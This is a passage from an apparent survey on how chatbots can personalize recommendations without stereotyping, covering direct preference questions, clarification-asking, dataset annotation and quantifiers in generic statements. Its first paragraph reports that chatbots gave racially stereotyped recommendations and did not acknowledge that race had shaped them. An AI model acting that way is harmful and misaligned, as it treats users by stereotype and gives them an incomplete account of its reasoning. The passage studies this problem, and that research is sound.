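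An app should ask for a user's country to choose units of measurement, but to suggest dinner it is better to ask about food directly. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots of the time gave racially stereotyped recommendations to Americans who revealed their race, and did not acknowledge that race had influenced the recommendations. A question such as "Which staple do you cook with?" gives the app the relevant information without inviting such guesses, and users don't have to disclose their religion or caste.

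Research on people's preferences about AI responses has found similar results. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), demographic information made predictions of individuals' choices less accurate. The paper describes direct questions about concrete features, such as response length, as more promising, but does not test them against people's later choices.

Models also have to detect when an instruction needs clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a training method that led a model to ask for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, its decision whether to ask was correct 84 percent of the time. These were general instructions, so the result does not show that the model would detect that the meaning of "a traditional family dinner" depends on the region.

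In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026), participants wanted chatbots to ask about their cultural and economic background but disliked having to explain it repeatedly. One suggested a page that users fill in once, like the form at a first medical appointment. The study did not test whether such a form reduces stereotyping.

### Describing the sample and adding quantifiers

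Dataset builders can also keep the country label and report who gave the answers. *DaKultur* (2025), a Danish evaluation of chatbots, invited contributors to give their age, gender and the region where they grew up. An entry in INDICA's style could read "four of five participants from North India named jewellery" instead of "Indians give jewellery". Adding these details takes little work if the builders already have them, but it helps only if developers read them and keep them when converting the data for training. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what developers build or what models learn.

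Quantifiers have more evidence behind them, mostly from studies of people. Readers assume a trait is less widespread when a sentence says "most" than when it has no quantifier, although they often forget the word later. An editor can't add "most" to every entry and has to base the quantifier on a count, because some generics sound true even when few members of the group have the trait. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "pit bulls attack children".

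A few tests have also examined how wording affects models. Cilleruelo and colleagues tested which quantifiers Mistral-7B would accept in statements about social groups. When a statement began "people who are Catalan" instead of "Catalans", the model most often accepted "some". For invented negative stereotypes, however, it most often accepted "all" even with the longer wording. The model was small, and the test covered how it interpreted sentences, not what it learned from them. A direct test of learning would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on "people here eat rice" and another on "45 percent of people here eat rice", then ask both what to cook for a family in the hills.
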